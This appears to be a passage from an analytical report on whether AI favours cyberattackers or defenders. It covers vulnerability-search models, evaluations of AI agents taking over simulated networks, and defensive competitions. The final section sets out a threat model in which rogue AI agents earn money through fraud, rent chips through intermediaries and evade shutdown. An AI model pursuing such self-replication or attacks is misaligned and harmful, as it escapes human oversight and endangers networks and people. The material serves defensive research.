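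### Defenders that are dangerous themselves

Buterin hoped that an AI slightly weaker than the attacker's might be enough to protect people. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of a misaligned AI to protect humanity from it indefinitely, and may need others as well, such as skill in tracking suspects.

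The main reason is that both sides need the same knowledge, which is why former criminal hackers can become useful security staff. Both sides also have to search for vulnerabilities, especially when a single failure would do so much damage that defenders can't wait for an attack to reveal them. Even a very unequal conflict includes evenly matched fights. An occupying army may be far larger than a guerrilla force, but when two small groups of soldiers meet, both need to shoot well.

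Defenders can sometimes secure software without finding its flaws one by one, which the post treats as an important exception. Formal verification rules out whole categories of flaws and takes different skills from hacking. In the comments on the symmetry thesis, the writer gives the example of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. The thesis is therefore least convincing for new software that developers can verify, and more convincing for the mass of old software and for hunting an intruder that is trying to avoid capture. The writer calls the thesis "not well argued for" and possibly too strong.

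Commenters compared the symmetry thesis with the strategy-stealing assumption, which is closer to the hopeful argument. Under that assumption, the side with most of the resources can keep its majority by copying whatever the other side does to gain more. If both claims were true, the defenders' AI would only need to match the attackers' AI in capability. The thesis's writer suspects that neither is exactly right. Defenders can copy a hostile system that earns money or rents chips, but if it releases a disease, they gain nothing by releasing another.

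If the symmetry thesis is even roughly right, the compute majority has to protect the world with AI systems that could themselves cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 organisations each run one such system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of going wrong, because its owner misuses it, someone steals it or it turns out to be misaligned. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one system goes wrong within a year is about 63%. LeCun could reply that the other 99 would stop it, but they would have to do so before it caused irreversible damage. With only 10 organisations, the chance falls to about 10%, but far fewer defenders are left to stop a system that goes wrong, and the world is closer to having the single dominant actor that Buterin fears.

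## The view that the outcome depends on how much both sides spend

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the advantage of attack or defence changes as attackers and defenders spend more, whereas many arguments on both sides of the debate treat it as fixed. They built two simple models, one of an army breaking through a defended border and one of the search for zero-days. In both, increased spending by the two sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders once it is high enough. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If it holds, a compute majority that is too small at one level of spending could be more than enough at another.

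### Why attackers gain first

The zero-day model treats everyone who wants to patch a system as a single defender. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 10 flaws and each unit of effort finds one more, until none are left. If each side spends 1 unit, the attacker finds one flaw, and there is a 10% chance that the defender has found the same one, so the attacker's expected number of zero-days is 0.9. At 5 units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has found half of those on average, which leaves 2.5. At 9 units each, the expected number is back to 0.9, and at 10 it is zero, because the defender has found all 10 flaws.

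Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good if the attacker can go through the gap, so a defender who spends twice as much and closes the gap gets far more than twice the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in the Second World War.

Defenders gain in the end only if they can cover every opening and if covering an opening closes it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can cover every opening. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender who fired enough to block every path to the target would have to keep them from interfering with one another or hitting friendly forces. Without full coverage, if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many get through. Some cyberattacks may be more like missile attacks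 than like attacks on software flaws. Phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files, may be one, though Garfinkel and Dafoe leave it for later work. If filters and alert employees stop a fixed proportion of fraudulent messages, sending more will always mean more successes.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) draws on their argument to warn that a lead in performance or scale may not be enough where a technology favours attack. In its example from biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

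A better search tool counts as more spending in the zero-day model, because Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to mean the ability to find flaws. As both sides gain more chips and more capable AI models, the attacker's prospects therefore first improve and then worsen. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. More searching may help attackers at first, but two automated tools may also be more likely than two people to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

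### A worked illustration

A slightly different model shows what a majority changes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A system has *N* flaws, all equally hard to find. A side that spends *x* finds each of them with probability 1 − e^(−*cx*), where *c* measures how efficiently it searches, so returns diminish as spending grows. Attackers spend *A* and defenders spend *D*. They search independently, and defenders immediately patch whatever they find. A flaw is usable if the attackers have found it and the defenders haven't, so the attackers can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

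*N* · e^(−*cD*) · (1 − e^(−*cA*))

If defenders always spend *k* times as much as attackers, the number rises as both sides spend more, peaks at *N* · (*k*/(*k* + 1))^*k* / (*k* + 1), and then falls. The peak is 25% of all *N* flaws when the two sides spend equally, and about 3.5% when defenders spend ten times as much.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and spending is measured in units that make *c* equal to 1. One unit then gives a side a 63% chance of finding any particular flaw. If defenders outspend attackers ten to one, the average number of usable flaws that attackers hold peaks at 35, when attackers have spent about 0.1 units and defenders about 1. The average falls below one only after attackers have spent about 0.6 units and defenders about 6, by which time defenders have found 99.8% of the flaws. At that point, attackers still have a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw.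 To reduce that chance to 1%, both sides would have to spend about 80% more.

The majority only slightly reduces the total that defenders have to spend. To leave attackers with fewer than one usable flaw, defenders need about 6.1 units if they have a ten-to-one advantage and 6.9 if the two sides spend equally. Beyond 6.9 units they meet this standard however much the attackers spend, because on average fewer than one flaw remains for anybody to find. Before defenders reach that point, the majority limits the usable flaws attackers hold to a peak of 35 instead of 250. It also shortens the time that attackers hold more than one. If both sides start near zero and double their spending every year, that period lasts about 9 years with the ten-to-one advantage and 13 years without it.

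The exchange ratio changes along the way as well. Suppose defenders can tolerate no more than 10 usable flaws out of the 1,000:

| Attackers' spending (units) | Spending defenders need (units) | Exchange ratio | Largest hostile share they can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 23 | 4% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 68% |

A ten-to-one majority is too small in the first two rows and more than enough in the third. In the last row, defenders don't need a majority.

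### Few flaws or many

Which row resembles the real world depends on how many flaws there are compared with how many people find. Before AI could search for flaws, security researchers debated whether serious flaws were sparse enough that each patch noticeably reduced the attackers' supply, or so dense that patching hardly mattered. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender finds. If so, defensive searching does little to reduce the attackers' supply. The worked model gives the same result at low spending, where defenders who have found 5% of the flaws take away only 5% of what attackers find.

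Several studies, all done before AI search, tried to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. According to the news site CyberScoop, other people had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years.

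Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. It also notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, which isn't quite the question in the debate over whether governments should keep flaws secret. That measure is still useful for the contest between attackers and defenders, because developers can patch a flaw once it is public.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, 12.7% had also been reported by a second party. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. The paper also cites a 2005 study by Andy Ozment that found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's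 security bulletins.

The studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Herr and his colleagues counted reports to software makers, often from people looking for the same kinds of flaw in the same popular products. Ablon and Bogart followed flaws that their finders were trying to keep secret. Herr and Ablon (2017) emphasised in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the time allowed for rediscovery also makes a large difference.

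If the two sides search independently, defenders find the same proportion of the flaws attackers have found as they do of all flaws. A rate of 5.7% a year would then put defenders at an early stage, where more spending on both sides helps attackers. But low overlap doesn't prove that flaws are plentiful, because flaws may be few but all hard to find, or the two sides may be looking in different places. Searches can also be far from independent. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for three years.

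A 2026 LessWrong post, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that AI is ending a period in which attackers and defenders examined only a small part of the world's code. The post's guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If that is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in those programs. In the post's worked model, defenders who have found 75% of the flaws are just past the peak. Attackers hold 32 usable flaws if the defenders outspend them ten to one, and 188 if the two sides spend equally.

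The guess is based on the view that most severe flaws are easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, and that nobody had looked for flaws in most of these programs before. The writer accepts that it is also reasonable to expect each new generation of models to find subtler flaws. The guess does not cover programs that nobody has reviewed, where defenders may still be at the stage Rescorla described.

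Attackers have also lacked the labour to exploit all the flaws they know about. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those under active attack, while about 4,000 flaws were rated "critical", according to the same post. The writer thinks attackers left the rest alone mostly because they lacked the time. If AI removes that limit, attackers could do more damage even as their supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks.

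### Changing the assumptions

Some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flaws in the worked model take twenty times as much searching as the rest. With a ten-to-one advantage, both sides must now spend about eleven times as much as before to bring the number of usable flaws below one. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris that also suggests the last flaws are the hardest to remove. In that model, the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds was 9% in young software but only 0.8% in mature products. This may be because both sides find the easy flaws early and later find different hard ones.

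Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a month and defenders take a month on average to find each one. Attackers with a tenth of the spending would take ten months. In the long run, attackers would have about nine usable flaws at any time. Doubling both sides' spending would halve that number, but no amount of spending would bring it to zero. If AI also doubled the rate at which developers add flaws, the number would stay at about nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

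Nobody knows how fast new flaws appear. Geer (2019) arrived at about 100,000 new exploits a year by multiplying a series of guesses. Murphy and Stone add that even bug fixes can introduce new flaws. The worked model also assumes that patches take effect at once, so it understates how long attackers can use a flaw. In a theoretical example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), doubling both sides' capabilities raises the expected total number of exploits from 34 to infinity, because defenders can no longer find flaws as fast as the attackers' activity grows.

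If both sides searched for flaws in the same order, the side that spent more would already have found everything the other side found. Defenders with even a bare majority would then leave attackers with no usable flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* suggests that two sides using the same AI model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws. But attackers can choose to look elsewhere. Some already avoid code that defenders test by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

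Suppose the defenders search 90% of the code and the attackers put all their effort into the other 10%. If the flaws are spread evenly, the spending that gave attackers 35 usable flaws at the peak now gives them about 61. To reduce that number, the defenders have to search the neglected code too, because searching their 90% more thoroughly has no effect on it.

The worked model counts the flaws that attackers hold at a given moment, but some attackers use a flaw as soon as they find it. The outcome then depends on who finds each flaw first, and *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* models the search as a race. If both sides search equally efficiently and defenders spend ten times as much, attackers find one flaw in eleven first, or about 91 of the 1,000. Doubling both sides' spending doesn't change that number, but it halves the average time before defenders also find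 a flaw that attackers found first. That helps against an intruder who needs weeks but not against one who needs minutes.

Attackers in that paper's game react to the defender's spending, which gives defenders another reason to invest heavily. In the worked model, each additional unit of defence multiplies the attackers' cost per usable flaw by about 2.7, so five units make a usable flaw almost 150 times as expensive. That might deter a criminal seeking profit, but it might not deter a state with a particular target or a rogue AI with few other options.

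Murphy and Stone's more practical objection is that defenders benefit from higher spending only if they actually spend more, and many companies don't. Forecasts put spending on cyberdefence at $213 billion in 2025, but large technology companies invest far more readily than most others, and firms that neglect security tend to raise their budgets only after a successful attack. If the defenders in the worked model stop at 1 unit while attackers keep spending, the number of usable flaws climbs towards 368 and never falls. Spending by large software makers also protects their customers, but those customers often run software and systems of their own that nobody else will check.

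### Defences behind the software

The scaling argument covers only the search for unknown flaws. An attacker who finds one may still have to get past passwords, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual activity. Lohn's 2025 survey collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

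*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models these later barriers. At present, a million copies of the same malicious program will usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI agents could instead make each attempt different. If every attempt has a probability *p* of passing each of *n* independent defences, the chance that at least one of *M* attempts passes them all is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*M*. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep this chance at 0.1% against five attempts. Keeping it there against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, takes only about 15 more such defences, for a total of 25.

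Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they have broken a defence, they can get past it every time. Defenders then have to detect them during their attempts. In his example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through all 15 undetected is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences reduces that chance to roughly one in 100 million.

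In this calculation, the defender needs to spend less relative to the attacker as the number of attempts grows, and there is no early period in which higher spending on both sides favours the attacker. But the calculation assumes that the defences fail independently. If 25 security products all run on the same flawed operating system, an attacker who controls that system may be able to switch them all off. Each defence can also slow people's work or add expense, so an organisation may stop adding defences while it still has compute left.

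In Lohn's model, the attackers' speed relative to the defenders' matters much more than the number of attacks. If attackers get through each defence twice as fast and detection does not improve, defenders need about twice as many defences to keep a single attack's chance of success the same. If both sides speed up equally, that chance does not change, although attackers have time for more attempts. Defenders can also slow attackers without detecting them faster, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or limiting how quickly data can leave the network.

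## What compute buys each side: the measurements

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Replacing them would require measuring how much attack and how much defence a given amount of compute provides. So far, researchers have mostly measured the two separately, testing attacking agents without a live opponent and defending agents on software that nobody was attacking.

### A simulated attack on a company

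The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the best-documented test of attack, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The 32-step attack on this network led Breunig to compare security to proof of work. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. The agent has 100 million tokens for each attempt.

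In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later round, reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

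In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the first open-weight model to finish. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it finished 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Four closed models had already finished, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026).

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a 45% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck, although the Cooling Tower result suggests some of it is real.

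The network also has no active defenders or security tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Its builders made sure that there was a path to the end. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the test measures how the attacker's success rises with its own investment while the defender's investment stays close to zero.

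### More tokens or a better model

A compute majority is most useful if a side with weaker models can win by running them for longer. AISI has studied this by giving agents larger and larger token budgets.

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allowed. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At this rate, a side with ten times as many tokens per attempt would gain only about 18 points, and raising the success rate from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. A large majority of compute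 therefore gives a fairly modest advantage on any one hard task, though it lets defenders work on many more tasks at once.

How much the extra tokens help depends on the model. Older models soon stopped improving because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, that length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one weaker recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Using up to 20 times as many tokens, the weaker model could therefore do longer tasks than the best models could with the smaller budget.

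The results for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested before Kimi K3, show where more compute may stop helping. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. Then it stalled, while Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of its budget. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

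More attempts would help only if GLM-5.2 has some chance of finishing. Ten failures can't tell us whether it does, because a model with a 1% chance on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

How a side divides its tokens also matters, because repeated attempts only help if each one has enough tokens to succeed. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each use as much compute as one attempt with 100 million, but on this evidence all ten would fail.

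The ExploitBench test gives stronger evidence that weaker models can't do some tasks. Models must turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working exploit. CAISI reports that the most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. If Kimi K3 had even a 10% chance on each flaw, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. CAISI calls the results preliminary, and a larger token budget might change them.

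On easier tasks, weaker models can do the same work for much less money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Defenders with a compute majority could therefore give routine work to cheap models and save the best ones for flaws that cheap models can't find. Attackers with access to one of the best models can divide their work the same way.

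### The price of an attack

Breunig's price of $12,500 for each Mythos Preview attempt works out to $125 per million tokens. This is best treated as an upper limit, because an agent uses most of its tokens to reread what it has already seen, and developers charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes. AISI later estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

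None of those cheaper models finished the attack, so these are the prices of failed attempts. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt cost as much as Breunig's ceiling, a complete takeover cost about $42,000 with the first version of Mythos Preview and about $21,000 with the newer one. The true figures are probably far lower. If an attempt cost $850, ten times as much as one with Opus 4.6, a takeover by the newer version would cost about $1,400.

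The number of tokens an attacker spends per success also depends on when they give up on an attempt. If the budget for each attempt is very small, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success takes many tokens. A larger budget lowers that number until most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or taken a wrong turn. An attacker who knows which budget minimizes tokens per success can stop there and start again, or move on to another target.

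Criminals can make a profit even if nearly all their attempts fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make it worthwhile to attack thousands of organisations that were previously not worth a skilled hacker's time. Suppose a successful attack earns $10,000. At $46 an attempt, the attacker breaks even with one success in 217 attempts, and at $1.19 with one in about 8,400. But an attacker whose model always stalls at step 11 earns nothing from a network where the valuable data lies beyond that step, however little each attempt costs.

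Prices are also a poor measure of compute. They include the developer's profit, unless the developer is selling access below cost to attract customers. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it ran both models through other providers. An exchange ratio measured in dollars could therefore differ a great deal from one measured in chips.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

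The largest test of automated defence so far is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help, trying to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers invented most of the flaws, basing them on old ones, so that they wouldn't be in the AI models' training data.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Bengio and colleagues' figure of 77% found comes from DARPA's first announcement, which put the number of planted flaws at 70. That figure also combines the results of all seven systems, so no single system necessarily found that many. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% and patched 25%.

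DARPA says that the teams spent about $152 per task, but this doesn't mean that a patch cost $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts four kinds of success as a task:

- an input that proves a flaw exists
- a patch
- a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report
- a bundle that links these together

The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. Including patches for flaws the organisers hadn't planted lowers the figure to about $6,600. Some of that money paid for seven systems to search the same code, and several teams could patch the same flaw. A defender with only one system would avoid this duplication but would probably miss some of the flaws.

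The seven teams used less than two-fifths of their combined budget of $945,000. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Twenty of the planted flaws remained unpatched when the competition ended. More compute might not have helped with them unless the teams had also designed their systems to use it well.

The scoring encouraged teams to repair flaws. A patch earned three to six points, while a proof that a flaw existed earned only one or two, and faster submissions earned more. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that stopped one attack on a flaw but not another would fail. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

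Even so, the systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhuo and colleagues point out that existing tests of automated patching also include too few checks that a program still works properly after the change.

The competition was also easier than ordinary software maintenance in that the organisers supplied ready-made test programs that fed inputs into the software, and did not score five projects that lacked them. Zhang and colleagues describe the competition as a successor to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, in which automated systems attacked one another's software while patching their own. The earlier contest came closer to measuring the exchange ratio, but it used specially made programs and took place before large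 language models were available. In 2025 nobody attacked the software, and a system succeeded as soon as it had written a good patch, before any user installed it.

### AISI attacks its own cloud

In July 2026 AISI described trying this work on its own systems. For two weeks its staff used AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its researchers' cloud platform. They worked on a copy with no real data and assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

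In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model found a way to reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. Finding the attack cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The model was acting as the attacker, so £150 is roughly what a real attacker with the same access and model would have paid to find the same route. The exchange ratio for the search alone was about 1. AISI still had to confirm the finding and repair the platform, whereas an attacker could have used the route immediately.

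Most of AISI's other costs were for human work. The staff tried three methods, and the one that looked cheapest was asking a coding agent to review the source code for security problems. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of the problems turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Some reports described deliberate choices by the engineers, or problems that another part of the system already prevented. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time. If three engineers had each spent ten days on the project at £500 a day, their time would have cost £15,000, at least 15 times as much as the tokens.

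AI can do some of the sorting. AISI sometimes passed the reports to a second model before its engineers checked them. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a wider trial in which participants identified 407 problems in government systems. One group used a model in a separate final stage to confirm that each finding was real. If this works reliably, defenders could use spare compute to reduce their engineers' workload. But someone who knows the system would still have to decide whether a proposed fix is acceptable, because a model can't always tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

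The exercise also tested detection on a small scale. AISI ran the same security monitoring on the copy as on the real platform. A basic commercial alert system detected nothing. A more advanced one flagged some of the agents' behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions and unexpected network traffic. Nobody was trying to stop the attack, and AISI doesn't say whether those alerts would have come soon enough to stop it.

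### Attackers and defenders at the same time

A few experiments have put attackers and defenders on the same network. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), AI teams played 23 15-minute matches on a commercial hacking platform. Both teams received identical machines with the same flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own, and all the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

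The winner depended on what counted as success:

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the machine | 13 | 28% |
| The attacker gains full control of it | 1 | 2% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| The defender patches a flaw and keeps every service running | 11 | 24% |
| The defender does both and nobody gets in | 7 | 15% |
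| Nobody gets in, whether or not the defender patched anything | 33 | 72% |

When defence meant patching a flaw, the defenders did better than the attackers, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. When it also meant keeping their services running, the advantage disappeared. Under the strictest definition, the attackers led by 28% to 15%, but there were so few matches that this could easily be luck.

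Balassone and colleagues emphasise these three comparisons, but two other rows are just as relevant to the hopeful argument. Only one attacker gained full control, and no attacker got into 33 of the 46 machines, though sometimes this was because the attacking agent was poor rather than because the defending agent was good. The strictest definition doesn't count machines that stayed safe without a patch, so it understates how often the defender's side avoided harm.

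Defenders also did a lot of damage to themselves. Eleven of the 23 matches had a winner, but only three were won by capturing data from the other team's machine. The other eight were decided by whose services stayed available. A hospital that shuts down its patient records to keep an attacker out may suffer much the same harm as if the attacker had shut them down.

The defenders had the advantage of full administrative access to their machines, while the attackers began with only a network address. But 15 minutes left the defenders little time to inspect a machine before the attack began. Balassone and colleagues recorded each team's total spending but not how it was split between attack and defence, so their results can't show whether the defenders would have done better with a larger share of the tokens.

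Attacks also rarely worked in a second set of contests. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a model called alias1 competed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines.

These results are probably a poor guide to attacks in late 2026. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one in these contests, could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. With the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Defending agents have also improved, but the 2025 matches don't show which side has gained more.

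Alias Robotics, a security company some of whose staff worked on the 2025 matches, has since built a test network with two partners in which AI attackers and defenders fight in real time. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, published by the company, claims that defenders no longer have to react more slowly than attackers. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so the claim needs independent confirmation. AISI is also adding active defences to its test networks.

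### An experiment to measure the ratio

Dividing one of these prices by another does not give a reliable exchange ratio, because the prices come from different software, models and goals. If patching a flaw costs $8,300 and a takeover costs $21,000, the ratio is 0.4, and defenders could tolerate a hostile share of 71%. If the attack instead costs £150, or roughly $200, the ratio is about 42, a hundred times higher, and the tolerable share is a little over 2%. Yet the defence and attack prices are not for the same contest: patching one flaw in an image-processing library, for example, would not have stopped either attack.

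A proper measurement would let both sides use known amounts of compute on the same network. The network would need ordinary software, working backups, security monitoring and simulated staff who complain when a service stops. It should contain both accidental and planted flaws. The organisers would have to build many versions of the network so that the result didn't depend on the peculiarities of one.

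The organisers would first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. They could record several outcomes in every run, such as whether the attacker gets in, whether it still has access a day later, and whether it destroys the backups. A defender that keeps the attacker out by shutting down essential services should also lose.

At first, both sides would use the same model. Each side would get a budget of 10 million, 30 million, 100 million, 300 million or 1 billion tokens, which gives 25 combinations. With 40 runs of each, the experiment would take 1,000 runs and at most 576 billion tokens. At the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6, this would cost about $490,000, not much more than the teams spent in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge.

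Suppose defenders can tolerate successful attacks in 10% of runs. Against attackers with 100 million tokens, they might lose 40% of runs with 100 million tokens of their own, 20% with 300 million and 10% with 1 billion. Defenders would then need 10 times the attackers' tokens at that level, an exchange ratio of 10, and could tolerate a hostile share of about 9% of total compute. Forty runs are too few to distinguish a 10% loss rate from a 15% one with much confidence, so the organisers would need extra runs near the threshold. If the ratio fell as both budgets grew, the result would support Garfinkel and Dafoe's view that defence eventually gains the advantage as both sides commit more resources. If the ratio rose, even a large majority of compute could become too little for a successful defence.

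The next set of runs could give the two sides different models. If the attackers have a model like Mythos Preview and the defenders have one like GLM-5.2, the organisers could find out how many more tokens the weaker side needs, or whether any number is enough. They could also give the defenders a head start of an hour, a day or a week to show how much hardening is worth compared with containment.

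Human work needs to be measured separately. In some runs, a person would have to approve each patch, as at AISI, while the attackers continued. If giving defenders ten times the tokens doesn't improve their results in these runs, they are limited by engineers' time rather than compute.

Finally, attackers should be able to choose their target. In a test with one network, the defenders can use all their tokens on the network under attack. With ten networks, they would have to divide their tokens before they knew which one would be attacked. The networks should share software in only some of these runs, to show how much shared code reduces the compute that defenders need.

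## How much compute hostile systems could get

At an exchange ratio of 5, hostile systems lose if they hold less than a sixth of the compute in the contest. A state might own enough chips to exceed that share. A criminal gang or a rogue AI system would first have to earn, steal or divert them. The hopeful argument depends on the assumption that it can't get many.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the first detailed estimate in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its account, rogue agents earn money through fraud and use it to buy or rent chips through people or companies that hide who the real customer is. The agents run more copies of themselves on those chips, and the copies earn more money. They would also have to keep the authorities from finding them and shutting them down. METR used 10,000 H100 chips as a benchmark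 for how large the population of rogue agents might become, and its staff disagreed about whether it would get that large.

Rogue agents could conceivably earn enough to rent 10,000 chips, which would cost about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. That price is based on an experiment in 2026 for which Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours at a cost of about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Newman estimates that cyberattacks and cybersecurity together cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although victims' losses are not the same as criminals' earnings. Rogue agents would also have to compete for that income with human criminals who use AI themselves.

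Ten thousand H100s are about 0.6% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI scales in proportion to compute, they could do the work of very roughly 40,000 people, with a range from about 2,000 to almost 2 million.

### Shutting agents out of the chip supply

In an online debate about rogue agents, one participant thought they would be hard to eliminate but still expected the world to shut them out of most of the chip supply. He expected their position to worsen over time as manufacturers and governments became more careful about who received new chips. He did not claim that rogue agents could get 5% of all AI chips, or as many as a well-funded company. Another thought that fraud would be hard to stop, but that stopping the agents from paying for compute would be relatively easy. A third replied that he had just rented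 24 H100s without any identity check.

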